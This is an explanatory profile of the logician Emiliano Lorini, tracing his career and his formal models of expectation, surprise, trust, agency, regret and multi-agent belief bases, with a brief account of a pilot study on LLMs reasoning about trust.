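# Emiliano Lorini: from cognitive science in Siena and Rome to logic for AI in Toulouse

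## Who is Emiliano Lorini, and how did he reach a senior CNRS post?

Emiliano Lorini is an Italian logician who builds mathematical models of agents with beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and of how these agents interact. He is a senior researcher at the CNRS, the French national research council, and works at IRIT, a computer science research institute in Toulouse.

Lorini works in artificial intelligence, on systems that reason with explicit statements and rules rather than systems that learn from large amounts of data. On IRIT's page *Research vision and topics*, he describes his general aim as "formal models of interaction between cognitive agents" and names logic and game theory as his tools. A few of these ideas recur throughout his work.

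### Agents, modal logic and possible worlds

A cognitive agent is a person or program that a modeller describes by its mental states. IRIT's *Research area* lists beliefs, desires, goals, intentions, internalized norms and emotions. Such a description works like an everyday explanation of behaviour, such as "she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry". A modeller can write "the robot believes that the door is open" without thinking that the robot has an inner life. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, such as a team of robots, or a social robot and the person it talks to. Agents in such a system usually need beliefs about one another's beliefs, and ordinary logic is not enough to represent these.

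Ordinary propositional logic joins statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Modal logic adds operators such as "agent *i* believes that" or "agent *i* ensures that", which can be nested, as in "Ada believes that Ben believes that it is raining". Logicians usually define these operators exactly using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Each agent has a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent could not rule out if it were in that world. "Agent *i* believes φ" is true at a world *w* exactly when φ is true at every world that *i*'s relation links *w* to.

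Suppose that Ada works in a windowless room while Ben stands at the front door, and that each knows where the other is. We need only two possible worlds, one rainy and one dry. Ada's relation links each world to both, because she can't tell which one she is in. Ben's relation links each world only to itself. If it is raining, Ben believes that it is. Ada believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry, because both worlds are possible for her. The statement "Ben believes that it is raining, or Ben believes that it is dry" is true in the rainy world because of its first half and in the dry world because of its second. Since it is true in both, Ada believes that Ben has a belief about whether it is raining, but she doesn't know which.

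The same pattern covers action. An agent ensures something if it holds in every outcome that the agent's choice leaves open, whatever the others do.

Modelling belief with possible worlds has two well-known problems. The number of worlds can double with every independent yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts allow more than a million worlds. Also, if φ holds in every world an agent considers possible, so does everything that follows logically from φ. The agent therefore believes every consequence of its beliefs, however remote, which no person does. Lorini worked in the possible-worlds tradition early in his career and later proposed a different starting point in a 2018 paper subtitled "Doing Epistemic Logic Without Possible Worlds".

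On the same IRIT page, Lorini describes his work as having two sides. He first designs a formal language, with a precise account of when its sentences are true, that is rich enough to express some interesting feature of social life. Then he studies its mathematics, asking whether a list of axioms and rules can prove every sentence that is true in all models (completeness), whether some procedure always stops with a right answer (decidability), and how fast the computation needed grows with the size of the problem (complexity). Where the answers are good enough, he turns the logic into algorithms that an artificial agent can use to reason and decide. Some check whether any situation could make a sentence true, and others check whether a sentence holds in one given model. The first side draws on psychology and philosophy, the second is theoretical computer science, and Lorini trained for both.

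### Siena, Rome and Toulouse, 2003 to 2009

The fullest source for Lorini's career is his own *Curriculum vitae* (Lorini, 2023), dated 23 May 2023. The first degree it lists is a master's in cognitive sciences from the University of Siena, in 2003. From June to November of that year he held a research grant at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC-CNR) in Rome, on a European Science Foundation project about the origins of humans and language. The CNR is Italy's national research council and is separate from the French CNRS, though the two occasionally run joint projects.

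According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi had been full professor of general psychology at Siena since 2001 and director of ISTC-CNR in Rome since 2002. So when Lorini, a Siena student, went to work at ISTC-CNR in 2003, he joined an institute run by a professor from his own university. Castelfranchi may also have supervised Lorini's doctorate, but Lorini's CV lists only the subject, university and year of that degree, not the supervisor.

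As a doctoral student, Lorini already had ties to both Italy and France, and to both cognitive science and computer science. In 2004, three years before he received his doctorate in Italy, he took a second master's degree, in computer science, at Université Paul Sabatier in Toulouse. He also lists himself as a participant in ILIKS, a joint French and Italian laboratory on "interacting knowledge systems" that the CNRS and the CNR ran from 2005 to 2011, with Laure Vieu of IRIT as its principal investigator.

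He returned to ISTC-CNR for 2006 and 2007 to work on MindRACES, a project on machines that anticipate events, under the European Union's Sixth Framework Programme. His CV calls this post a postdoc, although it began the year before he received his doctorate in cognitive sciences from Siena, which the CV dates to 2007. That same year he went back to Toulouse, this time to IRIT, for a two-year postdoc on ForTrust, a project on the formal analysis of trust that the logician Andreas Herzig led and the French research agency ANR funded. The CNRS hired him in 2009, and he has stayed at IRIT since.

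### From *chargé* to *directeur de recherche*

The CNRS employs its own permanent researchers, separately from university professors, at two main ranks, *chargé de recherche* and the more senior *directeur de recherche*. The senior rank is comparable to full professor, and despite the title, its holder need not direct a laboratory or a team. Lorini was *chargé de recherche* from 2009 to 2019 and has been *directeur de recherche* since.

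Lorini completed his habilitation between the two, in 2016, again at Université Paul Sabatier. The *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, or HDR, is a French qualification above the doctorate that entitles its holder to supervise research. A candidate typically writes an account of past work and then goes through a procedure much like a doctoral defence. IRISA's *Epistemic reasoning in AI* (2019), a page about a habilitation in Lorini's own area, gives a typical calendar, with reviews due on 11 March and a defence before a jury on 3 May. The CSAuthors database entry *Emiliano Lorini* lists his habilitation under 2016 as *Cognitive Agents in Interaction: a formal approach*, which is almost word for word the aim he states on his research page. His CV doesn't name the jury for either the habilitation or the doctorate.

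A French researcher without a habilitation can help to supervise a thesis but normally needs a qualified colleague alongside. Four of Lorini's doctoral students defended by the end of 2016, beginning with François Schwarzentruber in December 2010, and Herzig co-supervised all four. After that the co-supervisors vary, and one of them, Stefania Costantini, was at L'Aquila in Italy. By May 2023 Lorini listed eight completed theses and three in progress. Only one of the eleven, Xinghan Liu's, has no co-supervisor listed, so Lorini seems to have shared supervision as much from habit as because he once had to.

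He was also running projects well before the promotion. He led the ANR-funded projects EmoTES (2012–2014), on emotions in strategic interaction, and CoPains (2019–2023), on how an artificial agent might plan what to tell a person to persuade them. A smaller CNRS grant funded RoToM (2018–2019), on robots with a "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The CNRS also funded LEXIA (2022–2023), a collaboration with the University of Bologna on legal computer systems that can explain their conclusions.

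In 2014, five years into his job as a *chargé de recherche*, Lorini received his best-known distinction, the CNRS bronze medal, for his research in artificial intelligence. Each scientific section of the CNRS gives the medal once a year to an exceptional young researcher, according to IPhT's *The CNRS Médaille de Bronze awarded to Lenka Zdeborova* (2014). Unlike the gold and silver medals, it is meant for people near the start of a career. The 2025 winners at the head of the list in CNRS Sciences informatiques' *Médaille de bronze du CNRS* are all *chargés de recherche*, as Lorini was. The medal is evidence that his section rated him highly, and it makes his later promotion less surprising.

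Lorini has also received two conference honours. He won the best paper award at JURIX 2015, the annual conference on legal knowledge and information systems. According to the CSAuthors list, his only paper in that year's proceedings is *Influence and Responsibility*. In 2018, the organisers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the largest general meetings in the field, named him a distinguished senior programme committee member. This award recognises senior members who are especially good at overseeing the reviewers of submitted papers. IJCAI had also invited him the year before to present one of his journal articles, on the logic of games.

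### A philosophical readership

Lorini's degrees before the habilitation are in cognitive sciences and computer science, and his CV lists no degree in philosophy. But he has published in philosophy journals since the start of his career. The bibliography in Metodo's *Emiliano Lorini* includes four articles published between 2008 and 2016 in *Synthese*, a leading journal for epistemology and the philosophy of science.

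The earliest of the four, *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008), is a fair sample of how he handles a philosophical question. Someone who intends to open a door, pushes it and finds it locked has not opened it, but has done more than intend to. Philosophers call this middle step trying, or an attempt. Lorini and Herzig represent attempts separately in a modal logic, which they use to analyse how intentions change over time and how they lead to action through attempts. A philosopher can read the result as a theory of action, though to a computer scientist it is closer to a specification for a program that has to detect when its own actions fail.

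Some of his other work is closer to the foundations of logic. In 2018 he and Roberto Ciuni compared rival semantics for a logic of agency and time in a *Logique et Analyse* article, which is listed in Philosophie.ch's *Emiliano Lorini*. That year he also contributed to a volume on Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher who did most to bring possible worlds into the study of knowledge and belief. He has been on the editorial board of the philosophy journal *Topoi* since 2010.

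Economists are a third audience for Lorini's work. Université Toulouse Capitole lists a 2014 article in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, on how social ties affect people's ability to coordinate, that he wrote with Giuseppe Attanasi, Astrid Hopfensitz and Frédéric Moisan. Hopfensitz was then at the Toulouse School of Economics, and she, Lorini and Herzig supervised Moisan as a doctoral student. Lorini is also a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, an interdisciplinary institute at the Toulouse School of Economics.

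### Where he stands in 2026

IRIT's advertisement for a doctoral post starting in September 2026, *PhD position on Non-Classical Logical Reasoning and Large Language Models*, lists Lorini as a CNRS senior researcher at IRIT and as co-supervisor with Jean-Guy Mailly. The post is part of DesiRes, a project that runs from January 2026 to December 2029. Its researchers want to build a conversational agent that combines a large language model with logic-based tools for theory of mind, planning, and causal and ethical reasoning. They plan to test the combination with real users and compare it with other ways of improving a language model's reasoning, such as having it write out intermediate steps. Lorini is also on the jury for the French artificial intelligence association's 2026 thesis prize, according to AFIA's *Dates clés et règlement*.

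Some profile pages list his position incorrectly. The Toulouse Mind & Brain Institute's *Emiliano Lorini* still lists him as CR1, an old abbreviation for a first-class *chargé de recherche*. Underline's conference speaker profile, *Emiliano Lorini*, has "Professor" in the heading but the correct title, *directeur de recherche*, in the biography. The error in the heading may come from his teaching, since he has taught a master's course on logics for AI and multi-agent systems at Université Paul Sabatier since 2012 and undergraduate logic there since 2019.

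The offices he holds alongside his research are harder to date. The main one is co-head of LILaC, the IRIT team on Logic, Interaction, Language and Computation. Dominique Longin, in a list of duties on IRIT's website, says that he and Lorini headed the team together from April 2014 to February 2021. Lorini still described himself as co-head in May 2023, so he had held the role for at least nine years by then. LILaC is one of three teams in the institute's artificial intelligence department, alongside ADRIA and MELODI, and the department increasingly collaborates with linguists, psychologists, philosophers and economists, according to IRIT's *Nos partenaires*. The team's interests, as described in IRIT's *Welcome to LILaC team*, are much broader than Lorini's and include voting, argumentation and computer security. Its members have also built software, including LoTREC, a platform for quickly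 defining automatic provers for modal logics.

Lorini joined the steering committee of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse in 2022 and became an associate editor of *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals, in 2023. His May 2023 CV, the latest dated source for both roles, lists them as current.

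## What did he take from Castelfranchi's group in Rome?

When Lorini reached Rome in 2003, Cristiano Castelfranchi had worked at the CNR for more than thirty years. Much of his research is about what people must believe and want in order to trust somebody, envy them or feel bound by a norm. According to Castelfranchi's *Curriculum Vitae*, this approach grew out of his early search for an exact notion of a goal to replace the vaguer "motivation" that psychologists used at the time.

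Castelfranchi drew partly on control theory for his concept of a goal. A thermostat holds a target temperature, compares it with the temperature of the room and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. In a similar way, a goal in his theory represents how the world should be and guides what an agent does. He used goals, together with beliefs, to analyse social notions, studying norms with Rosaria Conte, trust with Rino Falcone, and emotions with Maria Miceli and Isabella Poggi.

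The method suits computer science because many programs for artificial agents already store beliefs and goals. Castelfranchi thought the notions in these programs were clear but psychologically naive, and he wanted to supply better ones. Lorini's part was mostly to write the analyses in logic. His *Publications* (2023) lists fourteen works with Castelfranchi in journals, books and published proceedings, all from 2003 to 2009.

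### Expectations, hope and fear

The first of the fourteen began as student work. In the abstract of a later chapter, *The Cognitive Anatomy and Functions of Expectations Revisited*, Lorini (2012) recalls that Castelfranchi was supervising his master's project when they wrote a short paper on expectations in 2003. The paper gave a logical definition of expectation and of four emotions that depend on it: hope, fear, disappointment and relief.

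In everyday speech an expectation can be just a prediction, but the Rome group's notion also requires the agent to care about the outcome. The *research themes* page of MindRACES, the project Lorini worked on as a postdoc in Rome, defines an expectation as a wish or goal about a future event together with a belief that the outcome is possible or probable. A traveller in Florence who needs the eight o'clock train to Rome and is sure it will leave at eight has an expectation, while a station cleaner who is just as sure but doesn't care whether it leaves has only a prediction.

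The four emotions follow from how the belief and the goal fit together. If the traveller wants to catch the train, he hopes to catch it when he thinks he probably will, and fears missing it when he thinks he probably won't. He is disappointed if he hoped to catch the train and then finds it gone, and relieved if he feared missing it and then finds it waiting. Disappointment and relief therefore depend on what the agent expected earlier, so a program that keeps no record of its past expectations can't represent either.

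In the 2012 chapter, Lorini splits an expectation into two quantities, the value of the goal and the strength of the belief. He uses them to account for the intensity of hope and fear, which a yes-or-no version of this analysis leaves out. For example, two travellers who are equally sure they will catch their train can differ in how much they hope to catch it, because only one of them has a job interview in Rome.

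### Surprise

In *The cognitive structure of surprise* (2007), Lorini and Castelfranchi distinguish mismatch-based surprise from astonishment. Their example of mismatch-based surprise is a traveller who arrives at the station and looks for the Rome train, confident that it will be there, and finds that it isn't.

The distinction depends on attention, because in their model an agent actively checks one representation of the world at a time and keeps other expectations in the background, from where it can retrieve them. Let φ be what the agent is checking ("the Rome train is in the station") and ψ what it perceives ("the Rome train is not in the station"). Mismatch-based surprise occurs when the agent perceives ψ while checking φ and believes that ψ rules φ out. Its intensity is the probability the agent gave to φ, so if the traveller was 90% sure the train was in the station, his surprise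 has intensity 0.9. ISTC's *Why do we feel surprise?*, a page for the general public, states the rule as "the more I was sure, the more I am surprised".

An agent can be astonished without such a conflict. In another of the paper's examples, Mary has told Bill that she will come to his office at six, and he is waiting for her knock. At 5:53 a policeman knocks instead. His visit doesn't contradict Bill's expectation that Mary will come at six, but Bill finds it very implausible given what he knows about who comes to his office. The intensity of astonishment is the probability the agent assigned to the perceived fact being false.

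Both reactions can occur together. If our traveller finds a steam engine where the Rome train should be, this rules out the train, so his mismatch-based surprise is still 0.9. But he would have put the chance of no steam engine being there at perhaps 0.999, which is the intensity of his astonishment. Lorini and Castelfranchi prove that when the two occur together, astonishment is at least as strong as mismatch-based surprise. If ψ rules out φ, then φ can be true only when ψ is false, so "ψ is false" must be at least as probable as φ.

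The formal definition of astonishment is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It requires only that the agent perceives something and has a background expectation about it, whether or not the two match. A traveller who glances at a station clock where he would have expected one therefore counts as astonished, though with an intensity close to zero. In practice, the intensity matters more than whether the definition applies.

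Lorini and Castelfranchi wanted to use surprise to explain when an agent revises its beliefs, which theories of belief revision had not done. These theories set out how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information, and the classical ones assume that every perceived fact leads to a change. An agent with limited time would then keep interrupting its work to reconsider what it knows. In their model, an agent updates its beliefs with a perceived fact only if it is surprised or astonished by it. For example, Mary, who is looking for a new shoe shop, doesn't change her beliefs when she passes a Japanese restaurant she had no expectations about, but she does when she reaches the square and finds no shoe shop.

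Lorini and Castelfranchi then have the agent update its beliefs when the intensity of either reaction exceeds a threshold, which is lower for facts that matter to the agent's current goals. To update, the agent discards the possible worlds that conflict with what it saw and rescales the probabilities of the rest, much as in Bayes's rule. They call this a rough approximation, partly because a surprised agent may instead decide that it misperceived.

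The framework has a more serious difficulty when surprise is greatest. If the traveller is completely certain that the train is there, his surprise at not finding it has the maximum intensity, 1, and he ought to revise his beliefs. But he can't, because he gives zero probability to the train's absence, and the same logic doesn't allow an update with anything to which the agent gives zero probability. Lorini and Castelfranchi acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover revision with information that contradicts a firm belief.

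Lorini and Castelfranchi also describe a third reaction, which they could not yet formalise. Sometimes a person sees something, works out from other beliefs that it should not have happened, and only then is astonished. To represent this, a model has to separate the beliefs an agent holds explicitly from those it could infer, and the possible-worlds semantics in the paper can't do so. They suggest a "belief base", a set of explicit beliefs from which the agent derives the others. Eleven years later Lorini made belief bases the foundation of his epistemic logic.

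The 2007 paper is openly driven by theory, and proposes distinctions about human surprise that experimenters had not necessarily drawn. It leaves out what surprise feels like. Its main criticism of earlier models is that they measured only how unexpected an event was, not how strongly the person had been expecting something else. Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso, who had built one of these models, later joined Lorini, Castelfranchi and the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein to write *Artificial Surprise* (2009), a chapter that compares the two computational models with each other and with a psychological model that Reisenzein had helped to develop.

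### Trying

A person can also be surprised by the failure of their own action. William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in an arm. When asked to raise it with his eyes closed, he tried and failed, like the person who pushes at a locked door, because someone was holding the arm down. He was astonished when he opened his eyes and saw that it had not moved.

Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi brought trying into logic as a separate step in the 2006 conference paper *Introducing "attempt" in a modal logic of intentional action*, and Lorini and Herzig developed the idea in their 2008 *Synthese* article on intention and attempt. Separating the steps makes it easier to say when an attempt succeeds. The agent performs the action if it tries and the remaining conditions hold, such as its arm being free to move or a door being unlocked. A robot that represents attempts and conditions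 separately can conclude from a failure that something blocked it, rather than that it never acted.

A puzzle from the philosopher Michael Bratman suggests that trying is distinct from intending, rather than its last stage. Somebody plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is sensible, since it improves the chance of hitting one. But a rational person doesn't intend two things that they know can't both happen. So the player seems to be trying to hit each target without intending to hit each. Lorini worked on this puzzle in a 2007 paper with Robert Trypuz and Laure Vieu.

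The 2006 paper joins the Rome and Toulouse sides of Lorini's career, as had a 2005 paper he wrote with Herzig and Luca Tummolini, another of Castelfranchi's co-authors. The 2005 paper gave a formal model of how people come to share beliefs through joint attention. The 2006 paper is the first in Lorini's list of published proceedings with both Castelfranchi and Herzig as co-authors.

### Trust

Trust is the clearest case of a theory that began in Rome and was formalized in logic in Toulouse. Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust had four parts: a person who trusts, a person they trust, an action and a goal. Lorini and Herzig then worked on this account in the ForTrust project. In 2008 a workshop paper with nine authors, including Castelfranchi, Herzig and Lorini, set out the basis for a logic of trust, and in 2010 Herzig, Lorini, Jomi Hübner and Laurent Vercouter published *A logic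 of trust and reputation*.

Ben-Naïm, Longin and Lorini (2014), in *Formalisation de systèmes d'agent cognitif, de la confiance, et des émotions*, restate the definition. Agent *i* trusts agent *j* to do action α, for the sake of goal φ, exactly when four conditions hold:

- **Goal:** *i* has the goal that φ will be true.
- **Ability:** *i* believes that *j* is able to do α.
- **Power:** *i* believes that *j*, by doing α, will make φ true.
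- **Intention:** *i* believes that *j* intends to do α.

In symbols:

Trust(*i*, *j*, α, φ) = Goal*ᵢ* φ ∧ Bel*ᵢ*(Capable*ⱼ*(α) ∧ After*ⱼ*:α φ ∧ Intend*ⱼ*(α))

The last three conditions are beliefs held by *i*, which can be false, so the definition allows for misplaced trust. Their example is a buyer who trusts a seller to send a product. The buyer wants the product and believes that the seller can send it, that the buyer will receive it if the seller does, and that the seller intends to send it.

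Many computer systems instead treat trust as a number calculated from past dealings and other people's recommendations. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini opposed reducing trust to a probability in their 2008 chapter *A non-reductionist approach to trust*. The buyer can't tell from a low score whether the seller is out of stock, uses a courier that loses parcels or is dishonest, and each problem calls for a different response. The four conditions let the buyer identify which belief has failed. Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ben-Naïm and colleagues point out that a reliability of 0.5 could describe an agent that succeeds completely half the time or one that always does half the job.

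Lorini still made some use of numbers. In 2008 he and Robert Demolombe proposed a graded version of trust in information sources. Ben-Naïm and colleagues likewise think logic captures the structure of trust well, while numerical methods are better suited to measuring its strength.

They also answer a narrower objection. In their logic, *j* is able to do α only if *j* could do it right now. But people trust a friend to collect them from the airport next week, even though the friend can't do it today. They reply that they are defining trust here and now, not potential trust. This is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by trust.

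A broader objection is that trust involves more than beliefs and goals. A patient may want an operation, believe that the surgeon is able and willing to perform it and that it will work, and still lie awake the night before. Ben-Naïm and colleagues claim only to capture the mental state that an agent must be in when it trusts, so their account allows that trust may also involve feelings. Castelfranchi similarly says in *For a 'Cognitive Anatomy' of Human Emotions* that analysing emotions into beliefs and goals is fundamental but limited, and that a full model must also include the body and what people feel.

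That reply doesn't help if the four conditions are too weak even as an account of the beliefs involved. The philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular walks. They wanted to know the time, and believed that he could take his walk, that he intended to, and that seeing him would tell them the hour. By the definition, they trusted him. Baier thought they merely relied on him, because if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without letting them down. The missing condition seems to be a belief that Kant was walking partly for their sake.

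### Can language models reason about trust?

Lorini returned to the Castelfranchi–Falcone theory in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with researchers in India and New Zealand. The team gave large language models the theory in plain English and asked them to apply it. Their version has three factors: the other person's willingness to act in one's best interest, their competence, and safety, meaning confidence that they pose no harm. The wording of the willingness factor is closer than the 2010 definition to what Kant's neighbours lacked.

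The study used four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first part, the models read five conversations between a professor, Daniel Hayes, and a prospective doctoral student, Alex Johns. Alex starts well, misses two deadlines without asking for help and finally leaves for industry. After each conversation, the researchers asked what each person's goal was, how much they trusted each other and how that trust could be improved. They added a summary of the model's answer to the next prompt to carry the story forward. In the second part, the models played a new assistant professor trying to win a student's trust, and then the student trying to win the professor's.

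The researchers scored answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched the first author's own. For the opening conversation, all four models scored 3 on the goals, and GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness, where it scored 2. The models did worse on the conversation after the second missed deadline. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma scored 3 for judging that trust was now low, but Mixtral scored 1. On safety, GPT-4o and Gemma scored only 1. The first author thought that Alex now felt insecure about losing the doctoral place, whereas GPT-4o had described a safe environment in which Alex could admit difficulties. GPT-4o also invented a request from the professor for a clear methodological approach.

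These results are weak evidence of how well models reason about trust in general. The standard of correctness was one person's opinion, and the published scores cover only two of the five conversations and one of the two role-plays. The prompt also contained the theory, so the models had to apply a definition rather than produce one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

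Debnath and colleagues, including Lorini, recommend using language models to suggest ideas for improving trust, not as an authority on it. They argue that traditional symbolic reasoning has struggled with the complexity of real situations, a notable criticism given Lorini's own work in logic. But they also propose using logic to make a model's assessments easier to inspect, and name the 2010 logic of trust as one starting point. The DesiRes project in Toulouse takes a similar approach.

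## What did he build in Toulouse with Herzig and Schwarzentruber?

Andreas Herzig, a logician at IRIT, led ForTrust, the project that brought Lorini back to Toulouse in 2007. By May 2023 Lorini listed 41 journal papers, nine of them with Herzig. Lorini brought theories of emotion and intention from Rome, while Herzig had already published on the logic of action, including a 2006 article on STIT, the logic of "seeing to it that".

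François Schwarzentruber was a doctoral student in the same team. Lorini lists himself as a supervisor of the thesis, alongside Herzig and Olivier Gasquet. The title page of the thesis, *Voir, savoir, faire* (Schwarzentruber, 2010), names only Gasquet as director and puts Lorini among the examiners, perhaps because Lorini did not yet have his habilitation. But Schwarzentruber calls Lorini and Herzig his guides in the acknowledgements, and thanks Lorini for regularly giving him things to model, such as emotions and ideas from game theory.

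### Agency

Philosophers developed STIT in the 1990s to describe what people bring about by their choices. Its central formula, [*J*]φ, means that *J*, which can be a group or a single agent, sees to it that φ, whatever everyone else does.

Lorini and Schwarzentruber's example is a plant that two people look after. Each can water it or do nothing, and the plant dies if both water it or if neither does. We can draw this as a table with the first person's choices as rows and the second person's as columns, so that each of the four cells is a possible world. The first person sees to it that φ if φ is true in every cell of the row they chose. Each row has one cell where the plant lives and one where it dies, so the first person can't ensure either outcome alone, and nor can the second. Together they pick a single cell, which determines whether the plant lives.

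The table assumes that any choice by one agent can occur with any choice by another, and that all the choices together determine the outcome. Chance can therefore affect the outcome only if the modeller adds it as another agent, such as the weather.

Rival logics of group ability, such as coalition logic, describe what groups *can* bring about but not what they actually do. They also make it hard to distinguish knowing that some available action would achieve a goal from knowing which action would. Someone who has forgotten the code to a safe knows that one of the codes she could enter would open it, but not which one, so she can open the safe in one sense but not in another.

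STIT has no names for actions, so a formula can express that an agent made sure the door was shut, but not that she did so by kicking it. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs, has names for actions but no agents. Its formula [π]φ means that φ is true whenever the program π has finished running.

In 2010 Lorini published two papers titled *A dynamic logic of agency*, which bring the two approaches together. The first, written with Herzig, deals with STIT, abilities and powers. Once actions have names, a logician can define ability instead of taking it as basic. A group can bring about φ if it has a joint action that leads to φ whatever the others do. The second, which Lorini wrote alone, covers a deterministic version of the logic, in which all the agents' actions together have only one possible result, and connects it to coalition logic and game theory.

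A logic for game theory must also express players' preferences. The same year, Lorini and Schwarzentruber published *A modal logic of epistemic games*, on a logic that also appears in Schwarzentruber's thesis. It has operators for the joint action that a group performs, for what each player knows, and for what is true in every outcome at least as good for a player as the actual one. Lorini and Schwarzentruber use these operators to define a best response, a choice the player could not have improved on given what the others did, and a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone plays a best response.

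### Regret

In Rome, Lorini had worked on emotions that depend on what an agent expected, such as disappointment and relief. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions* (2009), he and Schwarzentruber used STIT to define regret, which depends on what the agent could have done instead.

They start with the statement that agent *i* could have prevented χ. Let *Others* be the group of all agents except *i*:

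CouldHavePrevented(*i*, χ) = χ ∧ ¬[*Others*]χ

This is true when χ is the case but the others did not ensure it. If we hold their choices fixed, *i* had some option that would have made χ false. When the plant dies because both people watered it, each could have prevented its death by doing nothing.

To represent what agents want, Lorini and Schwarzentruber mark some worlds as good for *i*. A fact is good for *i* if it is true in all of those worlds, and *i* desires it if *i* knows that it is good. Regret then combines a desire with knowledge, where K*ᵢ* means "*i* knows that":

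Regret(*i*, χ) = Desires(*i*, ¬χ) ∧ K*ᵢ* CouldHavePrevented(*i*, χ)

Suppose that Ada plays rock and Ben plays paper, so Ada loses. Let χ be "Ada has not won". We can check the definition in three steps:

1. **Desire:** The worlds that are good for Ada are those where she wins, and she knows this. She therefore desires ¬χ.
2. **Prevention:** We keep Ben's paper fixed and vary Ada's choice. Rock loses and paper ties, which in this version counts as a loss for both, but scissors wins. Ben's choice alone did not ensure χ, so Ada could have prevented it.
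3. **Knowledge:** Both hands are on view, so Ada knows that scissors would have won.

Ada regrets not having won. If Ben had played scissors, she would have won with rock, and would know that she could have lost by choosing differently. Lorini and Schwarzentruber call this rejoicing. In this game, anyone who fails to win could have won by choosing differently, so at least one player has something to regret after every round. For the same reason, no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

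Schwarzentruber defines disappointment in the same way, except that the agent knows that the *others* could have prevented the outcome. A man who goes to a restaurant to meet a friend who never turns up is disappointed, but he doesn't regret the missed dinner, since he did his part. The Rome definition of disappointment required an earlier hope, and Schwarzentruber acknowledges that he has left expectations out. He also notes that STIT can't distinguish regret about acting from regret about not acting, because every agent in a STIT model has always made some choice. An investor who sold the wrong shares and one who failed to sell them therefore have the same kind of regret in STIT.

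The restaurant example reveals another problem if both friends stay at home. The only good outcome is dinner together, which requires both to be at the restaurant, so "I am at the restaurant" counts as something each of them desires. Each could have made it true by going, so by the definition each regrets not going, although going would have meant sitting there alone. Neither regrets missing the dinner, because neither could have brought it about alone. The definition checks whether the agent could have changed one fact, not whether the agent would have been better off overall.

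### Why they needed a smaller logic

The full version of STIT with groups is undecidable when there are three or more agents, meaning that no procedure can determine for every formula whether it could be true. Lorini and Schwarzentruber couldn't simply drop the groups, because "could have prevented" refers to the group of everyone except *i*.

Lorini and Schwarzentruber instead restricted how formulas fit together. In their fragment, "group *J* sees to it that" can apply to a plain statement, such as "the plant is alive", but not to another statement about what somebody sees to. They prove that any formula of the fragment that can be true is true in a model whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length. Deciding whether a formula can be true is then NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed model quickly, though finding one may take a very long time.

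Formalizing regret also requires operators for knowledge. With these operators, the problem remains NP-complete for one agent and becomes PSPACE-complete for two or more. A PSPACE problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but the known methods for the hardest ones can take exponential time. The standard logic of knowledge for several agents is already PSPACE-complete, so adding regret to it does not move it to a harder complexity class.

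However, the restricted fragment excludes formulas of the form "it is possible that *i* knows that she sees to it that φ", which are a natural way to express that somebody knows which code opens the safe.

In 2009 Lorini and Schwarzentruber had not yet found a complete list of axioms for the fragment. Schwarzentruber's thesis gives one, as does the journal version, *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (2011). But he says in the thesis that they still had no good decision procedure for the fragment, and that one would greatly help anyone building a system that reasons about these emotions.

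### Belief bases

Rock-paper-scissors has nine possible worlds, few enough to draw. The card game Hanabi has too many for any computer to list. When four players hold five cards each from a pack of fifty, there are about 5.5 × 10²³ different deals, as de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*.

Hand-built models are also artificial, because the modeller decides which worlds exist and which of them each agent considers possible. Nothing in the model explains why an agent considers those worlds possible. To represent a person who believes two sentences, the modeller must work out which worlds those sentences rule out and then draw the model.

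Lorini reversed this order in his 2018 paper on epistemic logic without possible worlds and in a longer 2020 article in *Artificial Intelligence*. He gave each agent a belief base, as he and Castelfranchi had suggested in 2007. Kurt Konolige had used belief bases for a single agent in 1986. Lorini's version has several agents, whose belief bases can contain sentences about one another's beliefs.

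A state in this framework consists of the facts that are true and the belief base of every agent. The links between states follow from the bases:

- An agent **explicitly believes** a sentence if it is in the agent's base.
- An agent **considers a state possible** if every sentence in the agent's base is true there.
- An agent **implicitly believes** a sentence if it is true in every state that the agent considers possible.

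Suppose that a tourist's base contains two sentences, *p* ("today is Monday") and *p* → *q* ("if today is Monday, the museum is closed"). The facts can combine in four ways:

| Monday (*p*) | Closed (*q*) | Does it fit the tourist's base? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Yes |
| yes | no | No, *p* → *q* is false |
| no | yes | No, *p* is false |
| no | no | No, *p* is false |

Only the first row is left, and *q* is true in it, so the tourist implicitly believes that the museum is closed. But *q* is not in her base, so she doesn't explicitly believe it and may well go to the museum anyway. If she forgets the rule about Mondays, the second row becomes possible again and she loses the implicit belief.

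The same method works for beliefs about beliefs. In the earlier example of Ada in her windowless room, the modeller had to draw links between a rainy world and a dry one. With belief bases, the modeller only has to give Ada the sentence "Ben believes that it is raining, or Ben believes that it is not".

The theory still uses possible worlds, despite the subtitle of the 2018 paper, but they are now computed from something simpler. Implicit belief is as idealised as before, since it still includes every logical consequence. The logic now also represents the beliefs the agent starts from, but not how far a real person reasons from them or how long that takes.

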